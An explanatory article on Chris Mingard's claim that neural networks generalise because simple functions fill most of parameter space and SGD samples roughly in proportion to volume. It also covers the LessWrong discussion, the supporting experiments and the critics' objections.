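# Chris Mingard's "Neural networks are fundamentally Bayesian" and the LessWrong debate about it

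## What Mingard wrote and how it reached LessWrong

*Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* (2020) is an essay by Chris Mingard, a researcher at the University of Oxford, about why neural networks generalise, or give good answers on data outside their training set. It appeared in Towards Data Science, a publication on Medium, and summarised three research papers. Mingard argues that far more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a given simple rule than a given complex one, and that the chance of training finding a rule is roughly proportional to the number of settings that produce it. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote two of the papers, brought the essay to LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). Most of the public debate about the essay took place there.

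### Why generalisation needs explaining

Skalse illustrated the puzzle in the LessWrong comments by counting the possible functions for a task with 10 classes, 50,000 labelled training examples and 10,000 test examples. Mingard and Skalse use "function" to mean a rule that assigns an output to every input, regardless of how it is computed. There are 10^60,000 functions on these 60,000 inputs. Of these, 10^10,000 give the right answer on every training example, one for each possible labelling of the test examples.

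Almost all of those remaining functions do about as well as guessing, which would label about 1,000 of the 10,000 test examples correctly. About 99.9 percent of them score between 9 and 11 percent. Yet training a neural network usually produces a function that does far better.

An older explanation from learning theory for cases of this kind is that a learner that can express only a restricted set of functions has few ways to go wrong. Skalse pointed out that neural networks are too expressive for this explanation to apply. Mingard reports that even a two-layer network can fit any labelling of 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, yet still overwhelmingly finds functions that generalise well.

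In a smaller illustration of his own, Mingard fitted five points from a slightly perturbed sine curve in several ways. A polynomial of order 5 has six coefficients, so five points almost determine it, and the fitted curve stayed fairly close to the sine. A polynomial of order 50 has 51 coefficients and can pass through the same points in infinitely many ways, and its curve generalised badly. A neural network with more than 10,000 parameters produced a simple curve that was not a sine but was better than the order-50 polynomial, even though its parameter count would suggest a worse result. When Mingard added points that required a more complicated curve, the network fitted those too. It therefore had the capacity for a complicated curve, but training on the original five points did not produce one.

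A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Mingard set out to find the source of the network's useful inductive bias, which the order-50 polynomial lacks.

### From parameter space to Bayes' rule

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of them. In *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, Flint (2021) gives a small example in which the inputs are two-by-two images with black or white pixels and the output is 0 or 1. There are 16 such images and therefore 2^16, or 65,536, possible functions. Each point in parameter space yields exactly one function, so one could in principle label every point with its function and compare the sizes of the regions belonging to different functions.

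Functions occupy regions of parameter space rather than single points because the final answer is discrete. In his follow-up essay, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, Mingard uses the example of a network that classifies digits as even or odd by whether its raw output is above or below zero. A slight change to one weight shifts the raw output a little but often leaves every classification unchanged.

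Several LessWrong readers needed clarification of what "function" meant here. One doubted that most functions fitting the training data generalise badly, since simple functions have more programs that compute them. But Skalse was counting input-output rules rather than programs, and many programs can share one rule, just as many parameter settings can. Another reader asked why Mingard's comparison involved test data at all. Skalse explained that a network can express uncountably many functions over a continuous input space, so the same one would never turn up twice in an experiment. He and his colleagues therefore treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same outputs on a fixed set of test images, and ignored the images' true labels. With 100 images and two classes, there are still about 10^30 possible functions. Mingard revised his essay after this exchange to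 make the point clearer.

Before training begins, the parameters receive random values, typically independent draws from a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution. The probability that a network with such random values computes the function f is written P_B(f). It equals the volume of f: the share of parameter space that yields f, weighted by the random initialisation. This is what Mingard calls the prior. Given a training set S, he applies Bayes' rule:

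P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P_B(f) / P_B(S)

P(S|f) is 1 if f gives the right answer on every example in S, and 0 otherwise. P_B(S) is the probability that a random initialisation fits all of S, which is the combined volume of every function that does. (Mingard describes this step in words as dividing by the number of such functions, but his formula divides by their volume.) The result, P_B(f|S), is the posterior.

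When the likelihood can only be 1 or 0, Bayes' rule gives zero probability to any function that makes a mistake on the training data and scales up the rest until their probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that only three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Then P_B(S) is their sum, 0.05, and dividing by it gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first function is three times as probable as each of the others both before and after the update, because any preference among the functions that fit the data comes from the prior.

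Mingard explains generalisation in three steps. First, the prior strongly favours simple functions over complex ones. Second, the posterior therefore favours simple functions among those that fit the training data. Third, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at each function with roughly its posterior probability. SGD is the usual training method, and it changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce error on batches of data. In symbols, the third step is P_opt(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S), where P_opt(f|S) is the probability that training with SGD or a similar optimiser ends at f after fitting S perfectly, and P_B(f|S) is the posterior probability of f.

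Mingard also explicitly assumes that the patterns behind real data are simple, for example that something fairly simple distinguishes a nine from a seven. Without this assumption, a bias towards simple functions would not help on the test set. To support the claim that the prior has this bias, he relies on experiments and on the Levin bound, a result from the theory of computation that limits how probable a complex function can be.

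The step about SGD most needed evidence. Flint remarks that people design optimisation algorithms to optimise, not to sample without bias, and that there is no obvious reason why they should find functions in proportion to their volume. According to many theories, SGD itself was the main source of inductive bias, through some hidden pressure towards well-behaved solutions. Mingard instead pictures the error as a landscape over parameter space and training as a walk downhill. A function with a large volume may also have a wide basin around it, and more random starting points will lead into a wide basin than into a narrow one. He grants that this is not self-evident and turns to experiments that compare the two probabilities. He concludes from them that the optimiser matters much less than the prior, although choices such as the batch size make small differences.

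### The dispute over the word "Bayesian"

In Mingard's sense, a network is Bayesian if training it amounts to drawing one function from the posterior. One could make the same draw without an optimiser by picking parameters at random, discarding them if the network gets any training example wrong, and repeating until it gets them all right. This procedure produces functions with exactly the probabilities P_B(f|S), but it would take infeasibly long, so Mingard and his colleagues had to approximate it.

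Specialists in Bayesian deep learning usually mean something else by "Bayesian". In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) argues that the distinguishing property of a Bayesian approach is marginalisation, "not the prior, or Bayes rule". Marginalisation means averaging the predictions of many parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. An ordinary network trained with SGD makes predictions from a single setting, so by Wilson's criterion it would not be Bayesian even if Mingard's approximate equality were exact. Training many networks from separate random starts and averaging their outputs would come much closer.

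One LessWrong commenter argued that if SGD works because it is Bayesian, making it more Bayesian should improve it, and cited a paper that had found the opposite. Skalse replied that the prior could favour simple functions, and SGD could roughly follow the prior while adding a small further bias towards simplicity. SGD would then beat exact sampling from the posterior, and the approximate claim would still hold. This reply is logically sound, so the claim does not imply that a more faithfully Bayesian procedure would work better. But the reply also makes the word "fundamentally" in the title mean less than a casual reader would suppose.

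Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter, objected to the title. A summary prepared for the newsletter had described the Bayesian framing as a distraction from the main point, that a network's architecture explains generalisation better than SGD does. Skalse replied that calling SGD Bayesian was just one way of saying that it finds functions in rough proportion to their volume. Shah compared this to calling Martin Luther King a criminal as a way of saying that King felt a moral responsibility to break unjust laws. He admitted that the comparison was exaggerated, but said that when he read the title he had been "thinking of something very different".

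Skalse conceded that the group's choice of probabilistic language "arguably could be mildly misleading", and wrote that he had originally wanted to express the ideas in geometric language. He also gave a counterexample. If every weight starts at exactly zero, SGD will certainly not behave like Bayesian sampling with the initialisation as its prior, because that prior gives all its probability to a single function and no amount of data can shift it to another. The correspondence holds only for some ways of initialising a network.

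Flint similarly called the Bayesian reading reasonable but not the most direct way to understand the result. He removes from parameter space every setting that misclassifies a training image, then asks whether SGD tends to land in the larger of the remaining regions. This restates the whole empirical claim without mentioning Bayes and is harder to misread.

### Publication and reception

The essay's main source is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, a paper by four Oxford researchers. Mingard was in the chemistry department, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis were in physics, and Skalse was in computer science. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June 2020 and revised it in October, and the journal published it in February 2021. The essay also draws on two earlier papers about the prior, from 2018 and 2019.

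Mingard published his essay in 2020, after that paper was submitted and before Skalse linked to the essay. Skalse and Flint cite it as "Neural networks are fundamentally Bayesian", as does Mingard in his follow-up, but the surviving copy has "(almost)" in the title. The qualified wording is closer to the paper, whose full title is a question followed by "Well, almost".

Skalse (2020), in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, introduced the work to LessWrong and to the Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment research. The post was up by 29 December 2020, the date of the earliest LessWrong post that links to it. In this short post, Skalse gives the main credit to Mingard and Valle-Pérez and mostly explains why alignment researchers should care. He argues that neural networks, or something similar, may well form part of a future artificial general intelligence,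 and that people will then want to predict how they behave in new situations. He regards inductive bias as the key to that and to more specific problems, such as adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) and mesa-optimisation (in which training produces a model that itself pursues a goal, possibly not the one its trainers intended).

He later added a link to Mingard's follow-up, which covers the prior in more detail and which Mingard says is best thought of as a prequel. The two essays reached well beyond the papers' readers. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a later LessWrong post, attributes many people's informal understanding of the subject to the essays. Its author thinks well of the research but warns that quotable takeaways from technical work are easy to misunderstand out of context.

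Skalse's post was also in LessWrong's 2020 Review, in which users nominated posts from that year, reviewed them and voted on which had made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts, and 121 received the review they needed to enter the final vote. One reviewer in *Reviews 2020* ranks the research behind Skalse's post above all other work done by then to explain neural networks, but complains that the papers bury their key ideas in a lot of less interesting material. *2020 Review Article* (2022), a survey of the nominated posts, singles out the amount of discussion in the post's comments.

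Mingard did most of his arguing in the comments on Flint's post, which he joined in May 2021. Flint had written the post after a few days of reading, as an outsider trying to restate several years of technical work, and he judged the results suggestive but not decisive. Mingard agreed with a critic that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, was not the best measure of the simplicity that networks favour, and said his essay should have explained how many steps lay between that idea and the experiments. But when another commenter expected SGD's resemblance to random sampling to break down on harder problems, Mingard answered that random sampling from a well-biased parameter space was the sensible null hypothesis for large networks, which nobody had yet tested in this way. He invited anyone with a better case for SGD to make it.

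## The theory that simple functions take up more parameter space

Mingard's explanation of generalisation begins with the claim that a randomly initialised network is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. If this is wrong, the explanation fails even if training closely follows the prior.

### The Levin bound

The theoretical support comes from a theorem of Leonid Levin's, which Mingard adapts in *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*:

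P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1))

P(f) is the prior probability of f, which his first essay writes as P_B(f). K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. O(1) is a constant that depends on the network but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability a function can have.

Skalse sketched the proof in the LessWrong comments. Suppose that there are finitely many parameter settings. A program can run through them all, work out which function each one produces, and count how often each function comes up. It can then build a Huffman code, which gives short codewords to common items and long ones to rare items. A function with probability P(f) gets a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, so one that comes up once in 1,024 draws needs about 10 bits. The codeword and a description of the parameter-function map are together enough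 to reconstruct f. Therefore:

K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + K(map) + O(1)

Rearranging this gives the Levin bound, with the length of the map's description absorbed into the constant.

The proof requires a finite parameter space, but a network's parameters are real numbers, so Skalse called the theorem an intuition pump for neural networks. When a reader pointed out that computers store parameters with limited precision, Skalse agreed that the theorem does apply in that sense.

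The size of the constant is a more serious problem. A typical function of n binary inputs takes 2^n bits to write down, while the description of the network grows only with the logarithm of n, so the constant is negligible for large n. But with seven inputs a typical function takes only 128 bits, and a program that simulates a network could easily be longer. The researchers also have to replace K(f), which nobody can compute in general, with a practical measure of complexity. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, acknowledge that theory does not yet fully explain why the bound works so well under these conditions. They add that the bound shows only that any strong bias must favour simplicity, not that networks are biased at all. A map that gave every function an equal share of parameter space would also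 satisfy the bound.

### Evidence from untrained networks

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether networks have such a bias. Mingard drew 10^7 random initialisations of a network with two hidden layers and recorded how each one sorted 100 MNIST digits into even and odd. If every possible way to sort them were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^-30, and almost certainly none would come up twice. In fact, the most frequent one had a probability P(f) of about 0.05.

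This result shows that the prior is very uneven, but we need a measure of complexity to show that it favours simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a 128-bit string describes each function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) functions. The researchers drew 10^8 random parameter settings and scored each resulting string by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that repeat a few patterns. The highest probability of any function at a given complexity fell exponentially as complexity rose. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

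The network could also express complex functions, since the researchers trained it on 1,000 functions chosen uniformly at random and it fitted every one. However, 10^8 draws can only measure probabilities of around 10^-8 or more, so the plots show a tiny and unusually probable minority of functions, and the experiment doesn't directly measure the rest. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports similar results from later work on random networks, where most of parameter space belongs to functions of a characteristic and often low complexity.

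### A perceptron small enough to solve

In the comments on Flint's post, the reader drocta calculated some volumes exactly for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. The perceptron takes two binary inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when xa + yb + z > 0, where x and y are weights and z is a threshold term. All three parameters are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so parameter space is a cube of volume 8.

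To compute AND, the perceptron must output 1 only when both inputs are 1. This requires x + y + z > 0, x + z < 0 and y + z < 0, which together force z to be negative. Write s for −z. For a given s, both x and y must be below s while their sum is above s, and the points that qualify fill half of a square with side s. The volume is therefore

∫₀¹ (s²/2) ds = 1/6

and AND's share of the cube is 1/6 divided by 8, or 1/48. For OR, x and y must both exceed s, which gives an area of (1 − s)², a volume of 1/3 and a share of 2/48. For the function that always outputs 1, the area at each positive z is (1 + z)² − z²/2. This integrates to 13/6, a share of 13/48. The function that always outputs 0 has the same share by symmetry, so the two constants fill more than half of the cube. This surprised drocta, because a constant function puts four conditions on the parameters and AND only three.

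XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, takes up none of the parameter space. To compute it, the perceptron would need x + z > 0 and y + z > 0, and adding these gives x + y + 2z > 0. Since z must be negative for the output to be 0 when both inputs are 0, x + y + z would be positive, and the perceptron would wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1.

Mingard answered drocta with a theorem from the 2019 paper about perceptrons with n inputs and no threshold term, for any n. Let T be the number of the 2^n possible input combinations that the perceptron maps to 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the probability distribution over weights unchanged, then every value of T from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^-n.

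The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. The 2^n possible sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different value of T. For instance, with two inputs, if the first weight is larger in size, the patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− give T = 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The only function with T = 0 has the whole 2^-n, while the n functions with T = 1 share the same amount. Many more functions have T near the middle of the range, so each gets far less on average. Mingard and colleagues also proved that in infinitely wide networks, adding layers of ReLU units (a standard type of neuron) generally strengthens the bias toward lopsided functions.

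Lopsidedness is only one kind of simplicity. A function whose outputs alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 is very simple but perfectly balanced. It came up more often than other balanced functions in the experiments, and the theorem does not explain why. Mingard called the proven bias toward lopsided functions fairly trivial.

### The dispute over complexity measures

Shah found the argument from Kolmogorov complexity unconvincing because it seemed to apply to any machine learning algorithm. Any learner's probable functions have short codes, so the argument would predict that every learner generalises well. Skalse replied that the argument requires many more parameter settings than functions, and a map from parameters to functions that is simple and already biased. Not every algorithm meets these conditions. But he agreed that the argument does not identify the mechanism, since it applies equally to, for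 example, convolutional and recurrent networks, which have different inductive biases. Shah's objection therefore holds against the theorem as an explanation of why neural networks in particular work, but not against the measurements. Based on the empirical evidence, Shah thought the conclusion was probably mostly right.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the measurements too. Networks mostly deal with continuous inputs, such as brightness or position, which can be close together or far apart. Measures designed for strings of bits can lose information about these distances. Nostalgebraist imagined cutting a bell curve into pieces and moving some of them 100 million units away. The scattered version is no more complex than the original by a measure that ignores distance, but anyone who needs to encode values approximately will find it much harder to handle.

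Skalse answered that most complexity measures roughly agree, and that estimating probabilities by sampling requires discrete functions. The first point assumes what is in dispute, since measures that all ignore distance could agree and still miss what matters. The critical sample ratio, which the group also used, provides a better answer. It estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around real images, and it also indicated a simplicity bias, although on far fewer samples.

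John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepted that the bias exists but thought "Kolmogorov complexity" was the wrong name for it. Kolmogorov complexity takes into account every possible way of compressing a function, and he expected networks to favour something narrower and closer to smoothness. A file that a ZIP program can shrink has low Kolmogorov complexity, but ZIP cannot shrink many other files that also have low Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard agreed, and said he had brought in Kolmogorov complexity only because of the Levin bound. The experiments do not establish which measure of complexity is right.

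The distinction matters because Kolmogorov complexity is associated with Solomonoff induction, a highly regarded, idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. Solomonoff induction eventually matches any computable predictor, because every simple rule starts with a substantial share of the probability. A LessWrong commenter called interstice pointed out that the Levin bound provides only half of what this guarantee requires. It shows that functions with large volumes are simple, but a network could satisfy the bound and still give almost no volume to most simple functions.

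Mingard accepted this as well, and Skalse gave a counterexample. A program that copies its input to its output is very short, but an ordinary fully connected network struggles to learn it. A network trained only on odd numbers written in binary will not reliably copy even ones, because nothing in its structure makes "each output equals the matching input" a simple pattern. Mingard argued that this supports the theory, since a small volume in parameter space would explain why networks find the function hard to learn. He also cited theoretical work suggesting that such functions should be rare. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a broader criticism, accepting that the network prior may be interesting and may match real data but arguing that there is little use or even meaning in calling it a proxy for Solomonoff's.

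Mingard's argument doesn't depend on Kolmogorov complexity. It requires functions that fit real data to have a large combined volume, under whatever definition of simplicity makes that true. The PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem from learning theory, limits the expected error on new data to roughly ln(1/P_B(S))/m, where m is the number of training examples and P_B(S) is the combined volume of all functions that fit them. If a random network fitted each binary label with probability one half, P_B(S) would be 2^-m and the bound would be 0.69, which is worse than guessing. The bound would fall to about 0.07 if P_B(S) were 2^(-m/10).

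### Simple functions and simple outcomes

The 2022 LessWrong note on simplicity bias objects instead that even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a random network may still usually compute a complex function, because there are so many more complex ones.

Suppose there are 2^K functions of complexity K, for every K from 1 to 100, and each has a probability proportional to 2^-K. The total probability of the functions at each complexity is proportional to 2^K × 2^-K = 1, so all 100 complexities are equally likely. A particular function of complexity 10 is 2^90 times as probable as one of complexity 100, but the chance of drawing a function of complexity 10 or below is only 10 percent.

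If the bias is slightly weaker, at 2^(-0.9K), a single function at level 10 is still 2^81 times as probable as one at level 100. But the total probability of level K is now proportional to 2^(0.1K), so level 100 as a whole is 512 times as likely as level 10. Mingard's essays left out this effect, which Valle Pérez and colleagues had already noticed in a shallow image network whose random settings produced complex functions more often than simple ones.

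In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the total probability at each level of complexity. They again used functions of seven binary inputs, with a ten-layer tanh network. Researchers had not been able to change the strength of the simplicity bias much in earlier experiments, so some other property of networks might have explained the networks' success. In tanh networks the bias weakens as the initial weights become more spread out, so the team could compare a stronger bias, with a standard deviation of 1 for the weights, to a weaker one, with a standard deviation of 8.

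At 1, the distribution over complexity levels was nearly flat, as in the first calculation above. At 8, it was weighted heavily towards complex functions, even though the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias towards simplicity did much worse when the target was simple, usually settling on a function more complex than the target. Both networks did badly when the target was very complex.

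A flat distribution makes a simple outcome likely once there is enough data, though not before training. Suppose the true rule is at level 20 of 100, with a prior probability of about 2^-20/100. A function unrelated to the rule matches each label half the time, so after 64 examples the unrelated functions that still fit have a combined prior probability of about 2^-64. The true rule is then more than 10^11 times as likely as all of them combined. If all 2^128 functions had started out equally likely, the unrelated functions that still fit would together be 2^64 times as likely as the true rule.

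So the paper answers the 2022 note for this small system. Changing the spread of the weights could also affect training, which complicates the comparison. But the researchers used only the prior and the training data to predict the complexity of the functions that both networks learned, and the predictions matched the main trends.

The main dispute in the published *Peer Review File* was whether the answer carries over to practical networks. Referee 2 called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and still opposed publication after the authors' first reply. The authors compared their system to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnetism that physicists value because they can analyse it. They also added a test with 128 binary inputs, which gave similar results. Referee 3 supported publication but asked twice for a statistical test of the match between prediction and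 training. Referee 4 criticised the tone of Referee 2's report. Referee 4 also doubted at first that the paper added enough to existing theory about very wide networks, but recommended it after a revision.

Referee 2 was right about the gap in scale, although a simple system is a reasonable place to test a general mechanism. Mingard and colleagues found that more widely spread initial weights again led to worse generalisation on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they couldn't do the full calculation because the systems were too large. They also write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias at initialisation.

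### Singular learning theory and the parameter-function map

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also explains learning by the volume of regions in parameter space. It applies to models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures roughly how many parameters matter near a given setting. With enough data, a Bayesian learner favours regions where this number is low. Some LessWrong posts had presented this as the reason neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

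In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argued that a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple. He imagined a learner that fits polynomials up to x⁴ using 15 parameters. One parameter sets the constant term, the product of two others sets the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Given the single data point (1, 1), he argued, this learner would tend to learn x⁴ over simpler solutions, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged. In his view, the theory leaves out the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map, and these determine the functions a learner tends to learn.

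Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, was not sure which function it would favour in this example, but agreed that one could construct such cases. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with excess parameters can generalise at all, but conceded that it did not yet explain why neural networks in particular do. Skalse accepted that low learning coefficients probably do go with simplicity in real networks.

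*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objected that the theory does take the map into account, since Skalse's example works only because its map is so contrived. This is correct, but Skalse's main point still holds, because although the theory can calculate the consequences of a given map, someone still has to show that neural networks' maps favour simple functions.

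Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, proves a result of this kind for a related system, layered networks in which each node computes a randomly chosen logical function of all the nodes in the layer below. With two inputs and two layers of logic, there are 4,096 ways to choose the nodes' functions. An even split would give each of the 16 possible overall functions 256 of these choices, but 680 produce "always false" and only 168 produce XOR. With two more layers, the probability of "always false" is 31 percent and that of XOR is about 2 percent.

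As the network gets deeper, the probability of the non-constant functions first spreads almost evenly across levels of complexity, much as in the 2025 experiment. Much more slowly, the two constant functions come to hold most of the probability. Fink derives this exactly rather than estimating it from samples, but his nodes have no weights, and a function's probability depends only on how many inputs it maps to 1. XOR is therefore as probable as a function that copies its first input, although copying is simpler by most other measures.

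## Experiments comparing gradient descent with random sampling

Even if simple functions fill most of parameter space, training could still end at particular functions for reasons unrelated to their volume. Mingard and colleagues tested this in the 2021 paper that Mingard's essay is based on. They estimated P_opt(f|S) and P_B(f|S) separately for the same network and data, then compared the two probabilities for each function.

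### Estimating the two probabilities

In the main experiment, a network learned to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, a training set S of 10,000 images and a test set of 100. The researchers gave it random weights, trained it with SGD until it first got every training image right in a full pass through the data, and recorded its answers on the test images as a string of 100 bits, which identifies the function. They repeated this with new random weights each time, and the share of runs that end at a given string estimates P_opt(f|S). Mingard mentions about 10^5 runs in his essay, and the paper's main plot uses 10^6.

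Estimating P_B(f|S) by drawing random weights until they fit S is infeasible. A network that output each label at random would get all 10,000 right with probability 2^-10,000, or about 10^-3,010. Simplicity bias improves the odds, but even a success rate of 2^-1,000 would require about 10^301 draws per success.

The researchers therefore used a Gaussian process approximation, which treats the network as infinitely wide. In such a network, the output for any image is the sum of many small random contributions, so it follows a Gaussian distribution across random draws of the weights. The outputs for several images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly they are correlated. The researchers used a standard formula to update the distribution of outputs on the test images based on the training labels. They then drew 10^6 sets of 100 outputs from the updated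 distribution and converted each output to 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise. The frequency of each resulting string is the estimate of P_B(f|S).

This calculation is exact for an infinitely wide network if training minimises squared error. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, a different measure of error, for which the researchers needed a further approximation called expectation propagation. It tends to underestimate probabilities, so they rescaled its results. The correction factor was 3.59 for the MNIST network but 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. The cross-entropy plots are therefore better evidence of how functions rank by probability than of the probabilities themselves.

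### The match on MNIST

The same few tens of functions, out of about 10^30 possible ones, accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probability estimates for each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian process samples. SGD's average test error was 1.88 percent, slightly higher than the Gaussian process's 1.61 percent.

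To study functions too rare to sample, the researchers flipped randomly chosen test labels and calculated P_B(f|S) for the resulting functions. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* reports that the values ranged over 200 orders of magnitude, and Mingard argues that SGD would need a very strong bias to overcome such differences. Only about 167,000 of the 10^30 labellings make three errors or fewer, so the posterior must favour them enormously for typical samples to be this accurate. A million training runs can't measure probabilities much below 10^-6, so the direct comparison covers only the top few orders of magnitude. The researchers conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern for rarer functions.

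The match on hundreds of functions also provides less independent evidence than it appears to. The researchers found that networks misclassify different test images almost independently, and that a few hard images account for most of the errors. Suppose only two images are hard, and networks get them wrong with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The four possible functions then have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Any other method with the same two error rates and independent errors will match all four. The researchers acknowledge that agreement about the hardest images helps explain the wider correlation.

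Interstice found the match unsurprising for a related reason, since the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Mingard replied that it is unsurprising only if you already assume that SGD contributes little to the inductive bias. He is right that SGD and the Gaussian process could have tended to misclassify different images. But the experiment doesn't compare the two methods on kinds of input that differ from the training data.

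### Other networks and training settings

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and for several variants of SGD. Adding max-pooling, a layer that summarises small patches of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both the optimiser and the Gaussian process, as one would expect if the bias comes from the architecture.

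The overlap was weaker on two datasets without images. One network classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative after training on 45,000 examples. In the squared-error version, the functions found by both methods accounted for 77 percent of the optimiser's probability and 54 percent of the Gaussian process's, although there were only 2,200 training runs. The other dataset consisted of radar measurements of the ionosphere, with 301 training examples. The functions found by both methods accounted for nearly all of the optimiser's probability, but only 43 percent of the Gaussian process's.

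Training settings also affected the results. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error on MNIST from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered it to 2.14 percent. At a batch size of 128, the error was 2.20 percent with Adam and 1.02 percent with RMSprop, another optimiser. Training for 64 more passes after the network had fitted all the training data reduced Adam's error to about 1.7 percent and brought its probabilities closer to the Bayesian ones.

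Mingard calls such effects small, and they are compared with 200 orders of magnitude, but someone choosing an optimiser would notice that one makes half as many mistakes as another. The paper separates why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and treats the optimiser as important only to the second question.

The researchers explain the match by differences in volume so large that they outweigh everything else that affects where training ends. Louis had earlier studied a similar effect in evolution, where mutation and selection tend to reach the RNA structures that random sequences produce most often. If the explanation is correct, the match should weaken when the posterior favours some functions less strongly. The researchers tested this by randomising 20 percent of the training labels. The functions found by both methods then held 99.3 percent of the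 Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3 percent of SGD's. SGD's test error was 13.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process. So the match depends on the data as well as the network, and when it fails, SGD can do worse than Bayesian sampling.

### Objections to the fit and the approximation

Wentworth doubted that the plots justified the conclusion. Many points lay far from the line of equality, and he saw no statistical measure of fit. A strong correlation could show that the architecture contributes to the inductive bias without showing that SGD contributes little. After Mingard wrote to him, Wentworth reread the paper and accepted, based on a rough calculation from its figures, that the vast majority of the bias comes from the prior. He added that the calculation could not rule out a small contribution from SGD.

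By the paper's numbers, the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10^-30. A function with a posterior probability of 10^-2 is therefore 10^28 times as probable as average before SGD has any influence. If SGD then makes it ten times more or less likely, that is a change of one power of ten, compared with 28. This is a good argument that the prior is mainly responsible for excluding bad functions. It is much weaker evidence about which of the remaining good functions training will find, because a factor of ten matters a great deal there.

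Zachary Robertson, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, worried that the Gaussian process approximation was delicate and might not apply to real networks. Skalse replied that other researchers had used Gaussian processes successfully with standard image networks such as ResNet50. Mingard cited work in which bounds based on the architecture alone predicted the performance of modern networks. But predicting an error rate is an easier test than matching the probabilities of individual functions.

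An appendix to the paper gives a better answer because the researchers avoided the approximation there. They returned to the small network with seven binary inputs, chose 32 of the 128 possible inputs as training data, and drew 10^10 random parameter settings. The networks that fitted the data were samples from the true posterior. SGD's probabilities were of similar size, though with cross-entropy it found the most likely function about twice as often as random sampling did. Since this function dominated, even a factor of two could noticeably change the average test error.

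Robertson also pointed out that SGD normally stops when it reaches the edge of the region with zero training error, whereas random sampling can land anywhere inside it. He thought this might not matter, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.99 percent of the volume is in the outermost 1 percent of the radius. Skalse added that the extra training passes should carry SGD further into the region, and that they had changed the probabilities only slightly.

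Shah observed that SGD can't be identical to random sampling because random sampling would not show double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. He didn't think this contradicted the claim that most of the bias comes from the architecture and initialisation. Skalse even thought double descent was natural under the group's theory, with small models generalising because they can express few functions, and the bias towards simplicity taking over as models grow.

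Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, called the results strong evidence against SGD as the main source of inductive bias, but wondered whether SGD would look less like random search with more training. He also had trouble reconciling the results with his own experiments. The extra training passes provide some evidence against his suggestion, but only for networks that had already solved an easy task. Hubinger later described random search as a good first approximation of SGD, but remained unsure how much the differences mattered.

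### The argument about feature learning

The longest exchange on Flint's post was about whether the approximation leaves out something essential. Interstice argued that infinitely wide networks sampled at random do not learn features, whereas networks trained with SGD do. In feature learning, a network's early layers change during training to detect useful patterns. If learned features help with harder problems, the match found on MNIST might not hold for those problems.

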